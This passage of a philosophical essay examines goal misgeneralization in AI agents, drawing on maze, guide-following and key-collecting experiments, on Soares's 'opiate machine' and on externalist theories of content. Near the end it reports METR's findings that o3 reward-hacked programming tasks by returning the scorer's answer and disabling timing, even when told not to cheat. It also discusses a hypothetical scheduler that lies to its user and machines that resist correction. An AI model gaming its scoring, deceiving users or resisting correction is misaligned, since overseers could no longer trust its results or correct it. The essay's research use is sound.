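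Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse acquired several goals, including the intended one, and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Someone with a theory like Millikan's could say instead that the mouse has only the goal of reaching cheese. Heading for the top right and tracking the cheese both survived training as habits because the first brought the mouse close to the cheese and the second took it the rest of the way. When the cheese is elsewhere, the first habit no longer helps, and the mouse fails without malfunctioning or misrepresenting anything, like the antelopes whose high pasture dried up.

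These conclusions may not hold for the mouse whose cheese was always in the corner. It never needed to recognise cheese, and the experiments do not show whether its network has channels that track the cheese.

### Information and goals

Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations, but a network can carry information about an object without having the goal of reaching it. The network must also carry information about walls, and that information affects every route the mouse takes, but this doesn't imply that the mouse has the goal of reaching walls.

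Much research on the insides of networks looks only for information that an outsider can read. For example, researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Even setting aside the disjunction problem, which Petersen and Wentworth raise in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), named for the possibility that information goes unused, is about robots that follow spoken-style instructions. The researchers change "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk" and use probes to test whether the new target is readable inside the network, but a successful probe would not show whether the robot reaches for the milk.

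Mini and colleagues' evidence is stronger than a probe's, because changing the channels changed the mouse's route. But one of their experiments suggests that the channels work more like perception than desire. They recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the researchers had hidden the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference, though it should have made the mouse keener if the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese. If the vector instead represented that there is cheese at a certain spot, adding it would only repeat information the network already had.

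On this interpretation, the eleven channels are indicator states, and editing channel 55 gave the mouse something like a hallucination of cheese. The channels might also be pushmi-pullyu representations, as the frog's signal may be. In either case, any separate goal state would have to be in whatever makes the mouse approach the marked spot, and the researchers did not isolate that mechanism.

A weaker objection is that the channels steer the mouse only sometimes. The mouse is less likely to go for the cheese when the walk is long, but a person who wants cheese may also go straight home if the shop is too far away. Still, a mouse with no goals could behave the same way if it had one habit of heading up and to the right and another of turning towards nearby cheese. Straight-line distance to the cheese influences the mouse, which fits the habit of turning towards nearby cheese better than it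 fits weighing the cheese against the length of the walk. If the mouse reached the cheese by taking a long detour away from it to get round a wall, that would be better evidence of a goal.

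## The agent that keeps following a bad guide

A false belief explains little of what the CoinRun agent and the mice did. It is a more plausible explanation when an agent gets its information from someone else, since that information may be wrong.

DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team trained an agent of this kind for *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The agent moves around a hilly simulated world and has to keep visiting coloured spheres in a particular order, which the program picks at random for each episode and doesn't reveal. The agent earns a point for the first sphere it enters, whichever it is. After that, it gains a point for entering the next sphere in the order and loses a point for entering any other. It may go round in either direction, so with five spheres there are 4!/2 = 12 possible orders.

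The agent loses points when it searches for the order by trial and error. In training, it often shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order and kept to it. The agent earned nothing for following the bot, but a separate part of its training taught it to track the bot's position. The bot sometimes disappeared, so the agent also learned to remember the order and carry on alone. The researchers scored this ability on a scale where about 0.75 means the agent only follows and 1 means it follows and remembers perfectly. The agent scored 0.85 in open worlds with four spheres when its guides were recordings of humans, which it had never met in training.

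### The anti-expert

After training the agent, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 random seeds in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere and lost points at nearly every stop.

The agent scored far worse than a random policy. Standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1, whereas following the anti-expert led to what the researchers call "significant *negative* reward". Under the game's rules, an agent that follows the anti-expert into ten spheres gains one point at the first and loses one at each of the other nine, for a total of −8.

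According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, this failure "involved no coaxing at all", unlike most of the group's other examples.

The agent observes its latest reward, so it has access to the penalties. Shah and colleagues remark that the agent could, in principle, easily realise that it is visiting the wrong places. But they list its goal as imitating the demonstration, and *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) gives it as "follow the red agent", red being the guide's colour. On either description, the agent already achieves its goal by following the guide, so the failure is not a missed inference.

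### Belief and desire together

The agent may be pursuing points in the belief that the guide knows the order, or its goal may simply be to follow the guide. Both explanations predict the same path.

The difficulty is general, because what an agent does depends on what it expects and what it values in combination. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that the guide's next sphere is correct, and let b be whatever value it places on following the guide for its own sake, measured in points. Then:

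value of following = p − (1 − p) + b = 2p − 1 + b

If standing still is worth 0, the agent will follow whenever p is greater than (1 − b)/2. An agent that cares only about points (b = 0) follows if it thinks the guide is right more than half the time. If b is 0.8, the threshold drops to one time in ten, and if b is above 1, the agent will follow even a guide it knows is always wrong. Someone who sees the agent follow can infer that p is greater than (1 − b)/2, but can't work out p or b separately. An interpretationist therefore has to assign the agent a belief and a goal together.

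Watching how the agent responds to evidence can help, since a penalty should lower p and leave b alone. To illustrate, suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.99 that its guide is an expert. Suppose also that the probability of a penalty at each sphere is 0.01 with an expert, because the agent occasionally blunders, and 0.8 without one. By Bayes' rule, each penalty divides the odds that the guide is an expert by 80:

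odds after n penalties = 99 / 80ⁿ

The odds start at 99 to 1, then fall to about 1.2 to 1 after one penalty and about 1 to 65 after two. By then, the guide's next sphere has only about a 0.21 chance of being correct, and an agent that cares only about points should expect to lose 0.58 of a point by following the guide. With the anti-expert, the agent would reach this stage at the third sphere.

Greater initial trust would only delay this. To have even odds after ten penalties, the agent would have to start at 80¹⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁹ to 1. An agent that keeps following the guide after any number of penalties must therefore have a credence of exactly 1, be unable to learn from the penalties, or want something other than points. An agent with another goal may still want points too. In this example p never falls below 0.2, so an agent with b above 0.6 would keep following even if it updated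 perfectly and still cared about its score.

An agent that wanted points and distrusted the guide should at least stop following it, because standing still would lose no points. Being unable to find the order by itself therefore wouldn't explain why the agent keeps following.

### A guide that was never wrong

In training, no guide ever led the agent to a wrong sphere. The agent's developers describe training as building approximately Bayes-optimal behaviour into the network. An agent that behaves optimally for those conditions can assign zero probability to a guide being bad, and no number of penalties will raise that probability. A penalty received while the expert was present in training also meant that the agent had skipped a sphere or entered one by mistake, so the best response was presumably to go back to following the expert.

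So a credence of exactly 1 is less far-fetched for this network than for a person. But "certainty" may imply too much, because a person who is certain of her guide can still understand the suggestion that he is lost, while the network never needed to represent whether its guide was reliable. It is more natural to say that the network cannot learn from penalties that a guide is bad. The developers did find neurons that register whether the expert is present, and one that fires while the agent is inside a sphere, whatever reward it receives there. Other neurons may still respond to penalties.

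In one episode in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the bot demonstrated a wrong order for half the episode and then vanished, and the agent went on repeating the wrong order alone. Its goal therefore can't just be to stay close to the bot. Its goal may be to imitate the demonstration, or it may have a false belief about the order.

In the other episode, the bot led the agent correctly for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong order, and the agent followed it. This is harder to explain as a false belief. The agent had been earning points from the correct order, and in a similar episode where the bot vanished at the halfway point, it continued with that order alone. If it wanted points, it had good reason to do the same here. The false-belief reading requires that the agent either trusted the guide over its own record of what had earned points or believed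 the correct order had changed, which never happened within an episode. The different-goal reading requires neither assumption. Still, these are single episodes, and the guide never contradicted the agent's memory during training, so the agent may have had no settled way of choosing between them.

The dispute about the frog also applies to the agent's memory. While the bot is away, the agent must retain something like a sequence of spheres. On Millikan's theory, this memory is about the order that earns points, because it was useful in training only when it matched that order. It is therefore false after a demonstration by the anti-expert. On Neander's theory, the memory is more plausibly about the path the guide took, since that is what the network responds to, and it is accurate. Whether the agent has a false belief depends partly on which theory of content is right, not only on how the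 agent weighs evidence.

### False beliefs and capability

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent's failure can be goal misgeneralization even if a false belief is its whole cause. That depends on whether quick tuning could correct the belief. If a few episodes with bad guides were enough to teach the agent to distrust them, it would be capable of the task, so its failure would count as goal misgeneralization rather than a failure of capability.

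It is unclear which side of this line the agent falls on. With an anti-expert, the agent is supposed to notice the penalties and explore until it finds the right order. But its developers found that it could not solve the task when no bot was present. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as navigating the environment and imitating another agent, neither of which is the ability to discover an order.

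Some evidence suggests tuning would work. In an easier setting, with four spheres on flat ground and no obstacles, the developers trained an agent that learned first to follow the bot, then to remember, and finally to find the order by testing guesses, without the bot. But four spheres allow only three orders, compared with twelve for five. On harder tasks, agents trained without an expert made no progress. Since Shah and colleagues only require tuning to be quick compared with training from scratch, even fairly slow tuning might be enough.

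The developers suggested training with a wider range of bots so that the agent learns to imitate selectively. This could make the agent's trust depend on the evidence or weaken its goal of following, and a better score would not show which had happened.

### Keys that open nothing

A similar question arises about means and ends. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent collected keys by reaching them and used up one key for each chest it opened. Only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

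The number of chests the agent can open is:

chests opened = min(keys collected, chests in the maze)

Each key lets the agent open one more chest when there are four keys and eight chests. With eight keys and four chests, the last four keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

The agent may overrate keys as a means because it believes that another key will open another chest, as was true throughout training. Or it may have come to want keys as an end. Langosco and colleagues say it learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this may be because it encounters keys more often than it opens chests, which gives it more examples to learn from.

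The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in a corner of the screen, which show the keys it is already carrying. This supports the second explanation, because an agent that sought keys only to open chests would have used the ones it held. If the agent's goal is to get keys, it is also misrepresenting these pictures as keys that it can pick up. It is making no error only if its goal is cruder, such as reaching anything that looks like a key.

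There may be no sharp answer for an agent that does not plan. A planner works out a key's value from the chests it can see, so keys lose their value when the chests run out. Training can instead leave a network with a fixed tendency to approach keys, which developed because keys led to chests but no longer depends on there being any. Similarly, someone who saves for years to buy a house may be unable to stop saving after buying it.

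### Telling means from ends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal test of what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have removed its reason to act as it did. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed some other way.

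In symbols, the agent intends to cause outcome Y by following policy π if there is some alternative policy π′ for which:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

Here U is what the agent values and E is the average as the agent estimates it. The full definition also requires that Y contain nothing superfluous, which excludes side effects, and it allows Y to be fixed in only some circumstances.

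The test counts both means and ends as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip getting them if they were already there. So giving the maze agent a full set of keys would not show why it wants them, because it might stop collecting in either case. A better test is to guarantee the next step by having the chests open and give their reward automatically. An agent that wants keys only for the chests then has no reason to collect them, while an agent that wants keys as an end should keep collecting them.

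But the test works only if the agent knows about the guarantee. An agent that has never seen a chest open by itself may keep collecting keys because it still thinks it needs them. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals an agent's intentions under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it does as well as possible by its own standard under every change to its environment, and it must change its policy only when it gains by doing so. Such an agent has no false beliefs that make it do worse by its own standard, so assuming that a misgeneralizing agent meets these conditions rules out in advance the explanation that it misgeneralizes because of a false belief.

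Ward and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their test to the language model GPT-4. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, which would mean that its belief changed. They also suggest that it may have known all along and that the new wording made it weigh harmlessness more heavily, which would mean that its goal changed.

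The test therefore needs a control showing that the agent can learn the relevant facts and act on them. For the agent with the bad guide, researchers could first check whether, in other situations, it uses penalties to correct its course within a single episode. If it does, but keeps following the anti-expert despite repeated penalties, a false belief is a poor explanation for its behavior. If it never uses penalties, its persistence shows little about its goal. Tuning the maze agent on chests that open by themselves would be a less clean control, because changing the weights might change the agent's goal along with its beliefs.

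### The scheduler that knows better

Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that knows what its user prefers but pursues a different goal. The system learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets her friends in restaurants. Its designers want it to book meetings where Alice prefers, but it learns the goal of booking them in restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. The system knows that she prefers one, but reminds her how much she has been missing the curry at a Thai restaurant. When she says that she would rather not get sick, it tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

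The system knows what Alice prefers, so a false belief about her preferences can't explain the booking. The misrepresentation reading is hardly more plausible, because the system would have to aim to hold meetings where Alice prefers, know that she prefers a video call, and still treat the restaurant as meeting that aim. The different-goal reading explains both the booking and the persuasion. The system's claim about vaccines is weaker evidence on its own, since a system that sincerely believed the claim would say the same thing. We know the system is lying only because Shah and colleagues stipulate that it is.

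The agent with the bad guide is different because it receives the penalties, but nothing shows that it knows what they mean. A real scheduler might also store Alice's preference in a part of the network that doesn't influence its bookings, much as the CoinRun critic's estimates no longer influence the actor. The case that the scheduler has a different goal would then be weaker, even though it in some sense had the right information. To rule out a false belief in a real system, someone would have to show that the system has the relevant knowledge and can use it when choosing what to do. This is difficult with a game agent, but people can at least ask a language model what it was supposed to do.

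## A machine trained to make people happy

An AI system may know what people mean by a word and still pursue something else. In the LessWrong post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares (2023) imagines two systems that both seem to be trying to make people happy. In training, each tells people jokes, buys them flowers and listens when they need to talk.

After training, when the two machines are more powerful, one locks every human in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. This opiate machine pursued a concept of happiness that matched ours in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. The other machine spends most of the universe's resources on things that involve little happiness. This hoarding machine never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other desires, such as for energy and memory, whose balance during training happened to produce behaviour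 that pleased people.

Soares separates the two because they need different solutions. To avoid building the opiate machine, designers have to get its concept of happiness to match theirs even in extreme situations they can't create. To avoid building the hoarding machine, they have to get it to care about one particular concept.

He also worries that people who confuse the two problems will dismiss both. They may think that a smarter machine would understand what we mean by "happy", and he agrees that it probably would. In 2023, GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count as making them happy. But designers could reward a machine for making people happy, separately teach it what people mean by "happiness", and find that it pursues something wildly different from what it understands the word to mean.

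### One failure or two

Several readers doubted that these are separate problems. One argued that the opiate machine is a special case of the hoarding machine, since each behaved well only because of its actual goal. On this view, the remedy for both is to give the machine the right goal. One clean goal would differ only in degree from what Soares calls "a thousand shards of desire", and what counts as one goal would depend on the concepts of the person counting.

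The reader is right that there is no sharp line. Happiness may be a bundle of things such as comfort, laughter and company, and a machine that valued each of these separately might or might not have a single concept of happiness. But clear cases differ in ways that designers could observe. Suppose the hoarding machine told jokes only because its operators gave more electricity and memory to machines that amused them. If they gave it all the electricity and memory it could use, it would stop telling jokes, whereas the opiate machine would carry on.

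A member of Langosco and colleagues' team accepted the distinction but classified the machines differently. If the training reward is for making humans happy, and the opiate machine makes the humans in its cells happy, it still scores high on that reward. By the team's definition, the opiate machine would then be a case of misspecified reward, and only the hoarding machine would be one of goal misgeneralization.

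This depends on how much reward the cells would have earned, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. If the reward came from a device that measured pleasure in the brain, the cells would score very well and the reward would be at fault. If it came from a panel of people who watched the machine and voted, they would presumably vote against the cells, and the same behaviour would be goal misgeneralization. The member of Langosco's team acknowledged that extending a reward function beyond the conditions of training is "generally sketchy".

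Another reader suspected that it matters whether the people in the cells really are happy. If they are, the opiate machine has the right concept and the designers got what they asked for. Their mistake in that case was to ask for happiness, which Soares repeatedly advises against. The machine could be misrepresenting happiness only if the prisoners aren't happy, however good they feel, and most people would probably say they aren't.

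### Whether the word implies a mistake

Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is a misleading word for what both machines do, especially the hoarding machine. In his view, a primate that invents condoms isn't misgeneralizing a concept of genetic fitness, because it was never pursuing fitness.

Steven Byrnes replied that Soares was treating generalization as something an agent does in its mind and can do badly by its own standards. Byrnes uses the word to mean only that a system learns in some situations and then acts in others. Whatever it does in the new situations is how it generalized, and "mis" means only that the behavior is wrong from the programmer's point of view.

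A commenter named Joe objected that "misgeneralization" still suggests a natural, correct generalization exists. He offered "malgeneralization" for an outcome that is unwelcome rather than incorrect, but admitted that people might read it as short for "malicious generalization". Byrnes answered that a programmer whose code does something unexpected will say it did the wrong thing, meaning wrong relative to the plan in her head.

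Another commenter on Soares's post defended the term by saying that only the behavioural goal misgeneralizes. "Get the coin" described the CoinRun agent's behaviour well in training but badly afterwards. "Detects huskies" may describe an image classifier well until someone shows it a husky that isn't standing in snow. The commenter thought the term was partly an attempt to avoid hard questions about what a system's goal really is, since people in machine learning tend to be averse to philosophy.

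Byrnes's usage fits the 2022 definitions and is harmless as long as nobody concludes from the word alone that the machine has made a mistake. Joe's worry is also reasonable, because "misgeneralization" sounds like "miscalculation", and someone who miscalculates gets the answer wrong by a standard she accepts. Whether the opiate machine accepts such a standard is a separate question.

### Happiness and shmappiness

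One reader could not see the difference between the two machines. This reader thought that each was pursuing a different variety of "shmappiness", something that correlated with human happiness in training but not later, and that neither had ever tried to pursue happiness itself.

This is hard to dispute for the hoarding machine, but for the opiate machine it assumes that the different-goal reading is correct. Soares describes the opiate machine as optimizing "the wrong concept of 'happiness'". This could mean that the machine has the concept of happiness and wrongly applies it to drugged prisoners, or that it has the concept of shmappiness, which covers drugged prisoners, and applies it correctly. Both readings predict the same behavior, including the jokes, the flowers and the cells.

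The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the same problem about arithmetic in 1982. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and define a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of this person's past answers fit both "plus" and "quus". If she now says that 68 and 57 make 5, she has either made a mistake in addition or given the right answer for quus. Her dispositions can't settle which, because they show only what she will say, not what she ought to say. Similarly, the opiate machine's dispositions determine which situations it will treat as happy. If they also determined what its concept means, it could never apply the concept wrongly, which is the disjunction problem again.

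On teleosemantic theories, the machine's training would set the standard for misrepresentation. But nobody in training was locked in a cell and drugged, so being happy, feeling pleasure and giving high ratings may always have occurred together. If so, training did not single out happiness, just as it did not single out the coin in CoinRun.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, the machine has a community of people around it who already have the concept of happiness and talk about it.

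### Arthritis in the thigh

Externalism about content is the view that what a person's words or thoughts are about depends partly on things outside her. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a compound he called XYZ instead of H2O. In 1750, before modern chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Yet Putnam held that "water" already meant H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet dealt with.

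Putnam also admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred only to elms, because other people could tell the difference and he used the word as they did. He called this a division of linguistic labour.

Tyler Burge applied the idea to thoughts in 1979. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, including that it has affected his wrists and fingers. The patient tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

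Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same body and history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There the patient's belief is true, but it is not about arthritis, because the word covers something broader. Nothing inside the patient differs between the two cases, so Burge concluded that the content of his belief depends on how the people around him use the word.

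The patient's mistake about his thigh shows that someone can have a concept and still apply it wrongly. He was disposed to call the pain there "arthritis", but he understood that other people's usage and doctors' knowledge settle what the word covers. This deference is a disposition to correct his other dispositions, so his present use of the word can fall short of a standard he accepts.

Tim Crane rejected Burge's conclusion in 1991, arguing that the patient has the same concept in both communities, one that covers both joints and thighs. Philosophers call this concept "tharthritis", and it is the medical counterpart of shmappiness. On Crane's view, the patient's thought that he has tharthritis in his thigh is true, and his only mistake is believing that "arthritis" is the word for it.

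But the patient's reaction to the doctor supports Burge. If the patient had been worried about tharthritis all along, he would have learned from the doctor only to use a different word. Instead, he takes the doctor's remark as information about what is wrong with his leg.

### When a machine would defer

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever use the externalist tradition to model how people and AI systems could understand one another. Their examples include SmartCredit, an imaginary AI system that assesses loan applicants. People act on its outputs as though they were about credit risk, but its inner workings may look nothing like a loan officer's reasoning. For an externalist, the outputs can still be about credit risk, because their content can depend on how people trained the system and how they use its outputs.

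They also think that theories of meaning have been "excessively anthropocentric". If they are right, a machine would need only something that serves the same function as a person's deference, even if it works differently. The opiate machine's case then depends on whether anything serves this function for the state that guides its actions.

Suppose the designers tell a machine in words to make people happy, and it chooses its actions according to whether the result would be what those people call happiness. It has its own rough idea of happiness, which includes pleasure, but when competent speakers tell it that a case doesn't count, it revises the idea and acts on the revised version. Such a machine meets Burge's condition. If it starts building cells before it has learned that sedation doesn't count, it is in the same position as the patient with the sore thigh, and the misrepresentation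 reading is correct.

Now suppose the machine learned only from a numerical reward and came to seek a certain pattern of activity in human brains. It shares no word for this pattern with anyone, and nothing people say about happiness affects whether it counts a brain as showing the pattern. It therefore has no way to defer to others about what happiness is. Its target is shmappiness, so the different-goal reading is correct.

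The machine that worries Soares is less simple, because it has also learned what people mean by "happiness". It may defer to other speakers about the word as readily as Burge's patient did. But if a separate state directs its actions, this deference affects only how it uses the word. Similarly, a tobacco executive may accept his doctors' definition of health without making anyone's health his goal. So a machine can understand happiness very well and still have shmappiness as its goal, and questioning it about the word would not reveal this.

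Retraining doesn't count as deference either, because an algorithm changes the machine's weights without the machine treating anything as a correction. It is like changing a patient's mind by operating on his brain rather than by talking to him.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* opposes any such use of deference for language models. It argues that words have their ordinary meanings only if the speaker has the right kinds of intentions, that language models can't plausibly have these, and that deference can't replace them. The objection has some force, because Burge's patient seems to defer partly by intending to use "arthritis" as others do. If deference always requires an intention, it can't explain how a machine without intentions could have content. But the opiate machine pursues something in a planned and flexible way. If that is enough for it to have intentions, the objection doesn't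 apply to it. Otherwise, the machine probably has no goal to misrepresent.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider how much AI systems could differ from people in what they represent. They also argue that the facts that give an AI's states their content will be alien to some extent. Shmappiness could easily be an alien content, a category useful to the machine that no human language has a word for. If the facts that fix its content are alien too, a machine might accept correction from people and still not share their concept, or might share it without accepting correction in any form we recognise.

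### Whose usage counts

Deferring to experts works well for "arthritis" because doctors largely agree about which conditions the word covers. There is no similar body of experts on happiness. Some philosophers think happiness is pleasure, others think it is being satisfied with one's life, and ordinary speakers use the word for both. A machine that deferred to the first group might conclude that the people in the cells are happy.

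People who disagree about the nature of happiness can still agree about many cases. Hardly anyone who understood the opiate machine's plan would want it for themselves or their children, or describe it as making everyone happy. A deferring machine could learn from this agreement before philosophers settle what happiness is.

The goal that Soares recommends for the long run, "something like" coherent extrapolated volition, poses a harder problem. It is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought better about it. Soares points out that giving a machine any representation of this is more difficult than giving it one of happiness, because people have written much less about what a really good future would be like. Deference could help here, as it helped Putnam to talk about elms he couldn't identify. But Putnam relied on people who could identify elms. Nobody alive can say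 in detail what humanity would want after such reflection, so the machine would have to defer to a procedure that nobody has carried out.

### Correction as evidence and as interference

The two readings of the opiate machine predict the same behaviour until someone objects. Suppose the designers find the plans for the cells and tell the machine that people who are locked up and drugged are not happy. If the machine defers to them about what happiness is, their objection is evidence that the cells would not achieve its own goal, which gives it a reason of its own to stop. If its goal is shmappiness, it learns only that people dislike its plan and may try to prevent it.

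The difference can be put in terms of probability. Let C be the claim that the cells would satisfy the machine's goal, and let O be the event that people object to them. By Bayes' rule:

odds of C after the objection = odds of C before × P(O | C) / P(O | not C)

Suppose a deferring machine starts 90% confident that the cells count as happiness, so the odds are 9 to 1. It expects people to object with probability 0.05 if the cells do count and 0.95 if they don't. After one objection, the odds fall to 9 to 19, and its confidence drops to about 32%. A machine that pursues shmappiness expects people to object with equal probability whether or not the cells contain shmappiness, so its confidence stays at 90%.

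The calculation assumes that the deferring machine is not already certain, as the agent with the bad guide may have been.

Accepting correction doesn't prove that a machine defers. A machine that pursues shmappiness may abandon its plan because it expects its designers to shut it down otherwise. Soares mentions a machine like this, which cares about something else entirely but behaves well because it knows what would happen if it didn't. A correction that carries no threat would be a better test. For example, the machine might come across an old letter in which a man, now long dead, describes being sedated for months and how wretched his life had become. The letter would give a machine that defers a reason to reconsider the cells, but it wouldn't sway a machine that behaves well only to avoid being shut down.

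Resisting correction doesn't prove that the machine is pursuing a different goal. Patients sometimes argue with their doctors, and they are occasionally right. A deferring machine might resist because it thinks its designers have misunderstood the plan or speak for only a small minority. But its reasons would have to bear on whether the prisoners would be happy, and it would have to care whether they were. If it kept building while agreeing that nobody in the cells would be happy, it would no longer be plausible that it was misrepresenting the intended goal.

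A third kind of machine accepts every correction but still has the wrong goal, which is for people to *call* their condition happy. If told that drugged prisoners aren't happy, it will stop at once, because the remark shows that its goal hasn't been met. But persuading everyone to use "happy" for life in the cells would meet that goal just as well. Changing how people use a word wouldn't help Burge's patient. If he persuaded doctors to call his complaint arthritis, his thigh would hurt as much as before, and he would be no closer to knowing why.

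## Language models that can state the goal they fail to pursue

People can ask a language model what it was supposed to do, whereas they couldn't ask the maze mouse whether it was supposed to reach the line or the gem. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and in the process learns how people use phrases such as "cheating" and "what the user wanted". When a language model does something its users did not want, it can often correctly state what they did want.

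A correct answer about the intended goal makes it harder to claim that the model misunderstood that goal. But the answer may come from a part of the network that has little influence on the model's behavior, just as a real scheduler might store Alice's preference without using it.

### Gopher and InstructGPT

Two early examples come from 2022. In one, Shah and colleagues prompted DeepMind's language model Gopher with a description of a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. The computer asks for the value of any unknown variable and gives the answer once it has them all. The prompt also included ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables. Gopher then had to play the computer in new dialogues with zero to three unknown variables.

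The researchers tested Gopher on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. With one or three unknowns, it generally asked for the right values. With no unknowns, it still asked questions. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user typed 6. When the user asked for 9 − 8, it asked what 8 was. The researchers describe Gopher's behavioural goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

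Gopher learned this task from the ten dialogues in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The dialogues fit "ask about whatever is unknown" and "always ask something first" equally well. However, unlike the CoinRun agent, Gopher also had an instruction in English, which stated the intended goal and even mentioned expressions with "zero or more unknown variables".

Gopher might have mistaken the 6 for an unknown variable, which would be a misrepresentation. But then it should have asked about the 2 as well, and it asked only about the 6. The goal of always asking a question before answering fits better. Gopher may also have had no goal of its own in the dialogue. It had learned to predict text, and in all ten samples the computer's first line was a question, so another question was a reasonable prediction. The experiment does not show whether Gopher could have explained the instruction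 it failed to follow.

The other example is InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store. GPT-3, the model OpenAI tuned to make InstructGPT, followed the same question with more questions, including how to get away with murder. Tuning had evidently taught InstructGPT to answer questions, and Shah and colleagues describe its behavioural goal as being informative even when that is harmful.

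The paper leaves open whether this was goal misgeneralization, since the raters may have preferred such answers. If the raters disagreed with one another, it is unclear what the model should have learned from them.

### Cheating on programming tasks

Researchers have since asked models about their own behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the leading models of 2025 on programming and AI research. Its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), describes several of them reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

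In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code worked out the correct answer, timed o3's program and compared its output with that answer. The program found the scorer's answer, returned it, and disabled a step needed for accurate timing.

METR found reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench, including all 21 runs of one task. In a larger set of tasks, it found 8 cases in 1,087 runs. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, or because those tasks were harder. The true numbers may be higher, since METR's methods for finding suspicious runs missed some.

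After o3 produced a plan to cheat on a task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. The model answered "no" in ten out of ten attempts. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its cheating matched what the user wanted.

METR also added an instruction to the task on which o3 always cheated. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat.

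| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the result to combat Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The fall from 80% to 70% is two runs in 20, which could easily be chance. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

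*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, an independent rerun, tested whether o3 cheated because it misunderstood the task. It added a sentence telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own, but o3 kept cheating as before.

*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to. The models were also quite sensitive to prompt wording, so a single percentage is a poor measure of a model's general tendency to cheat.

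### A flaw in the reward

These cases are related to goal misgeneralization but have a different cause. METR did not reward o3 for its scores. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward, and kept cheating on similar tests. If so, the training reward was flawed, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward was correct.

The same fault can arise when people do the scoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of language models that carry out tasks autonomously, warns that training may reward models for appearing correct. It adds that even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions over a long task before anyone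 detects it.

Clear cases of goal misgeneralization are hard to establish in such models because someone would have to show that the feedback was correct throughout training. InstructGPT's developers could not be sure of that even for one kind of question.

The flaw in the reward also affects what o3's goal is about. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. But if o3 earned reward by cheating, its training rewarded high scores even when it did not achieve the intended goal. A follower of Millikan, who holds that a goal is about what training selected for, should then say that o3's goal is about something like a high score. They could not use o3's training history to argue that it misrepresents the intended goal, though they could make that argument about the CoinRun agent.

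### What o3's answers show

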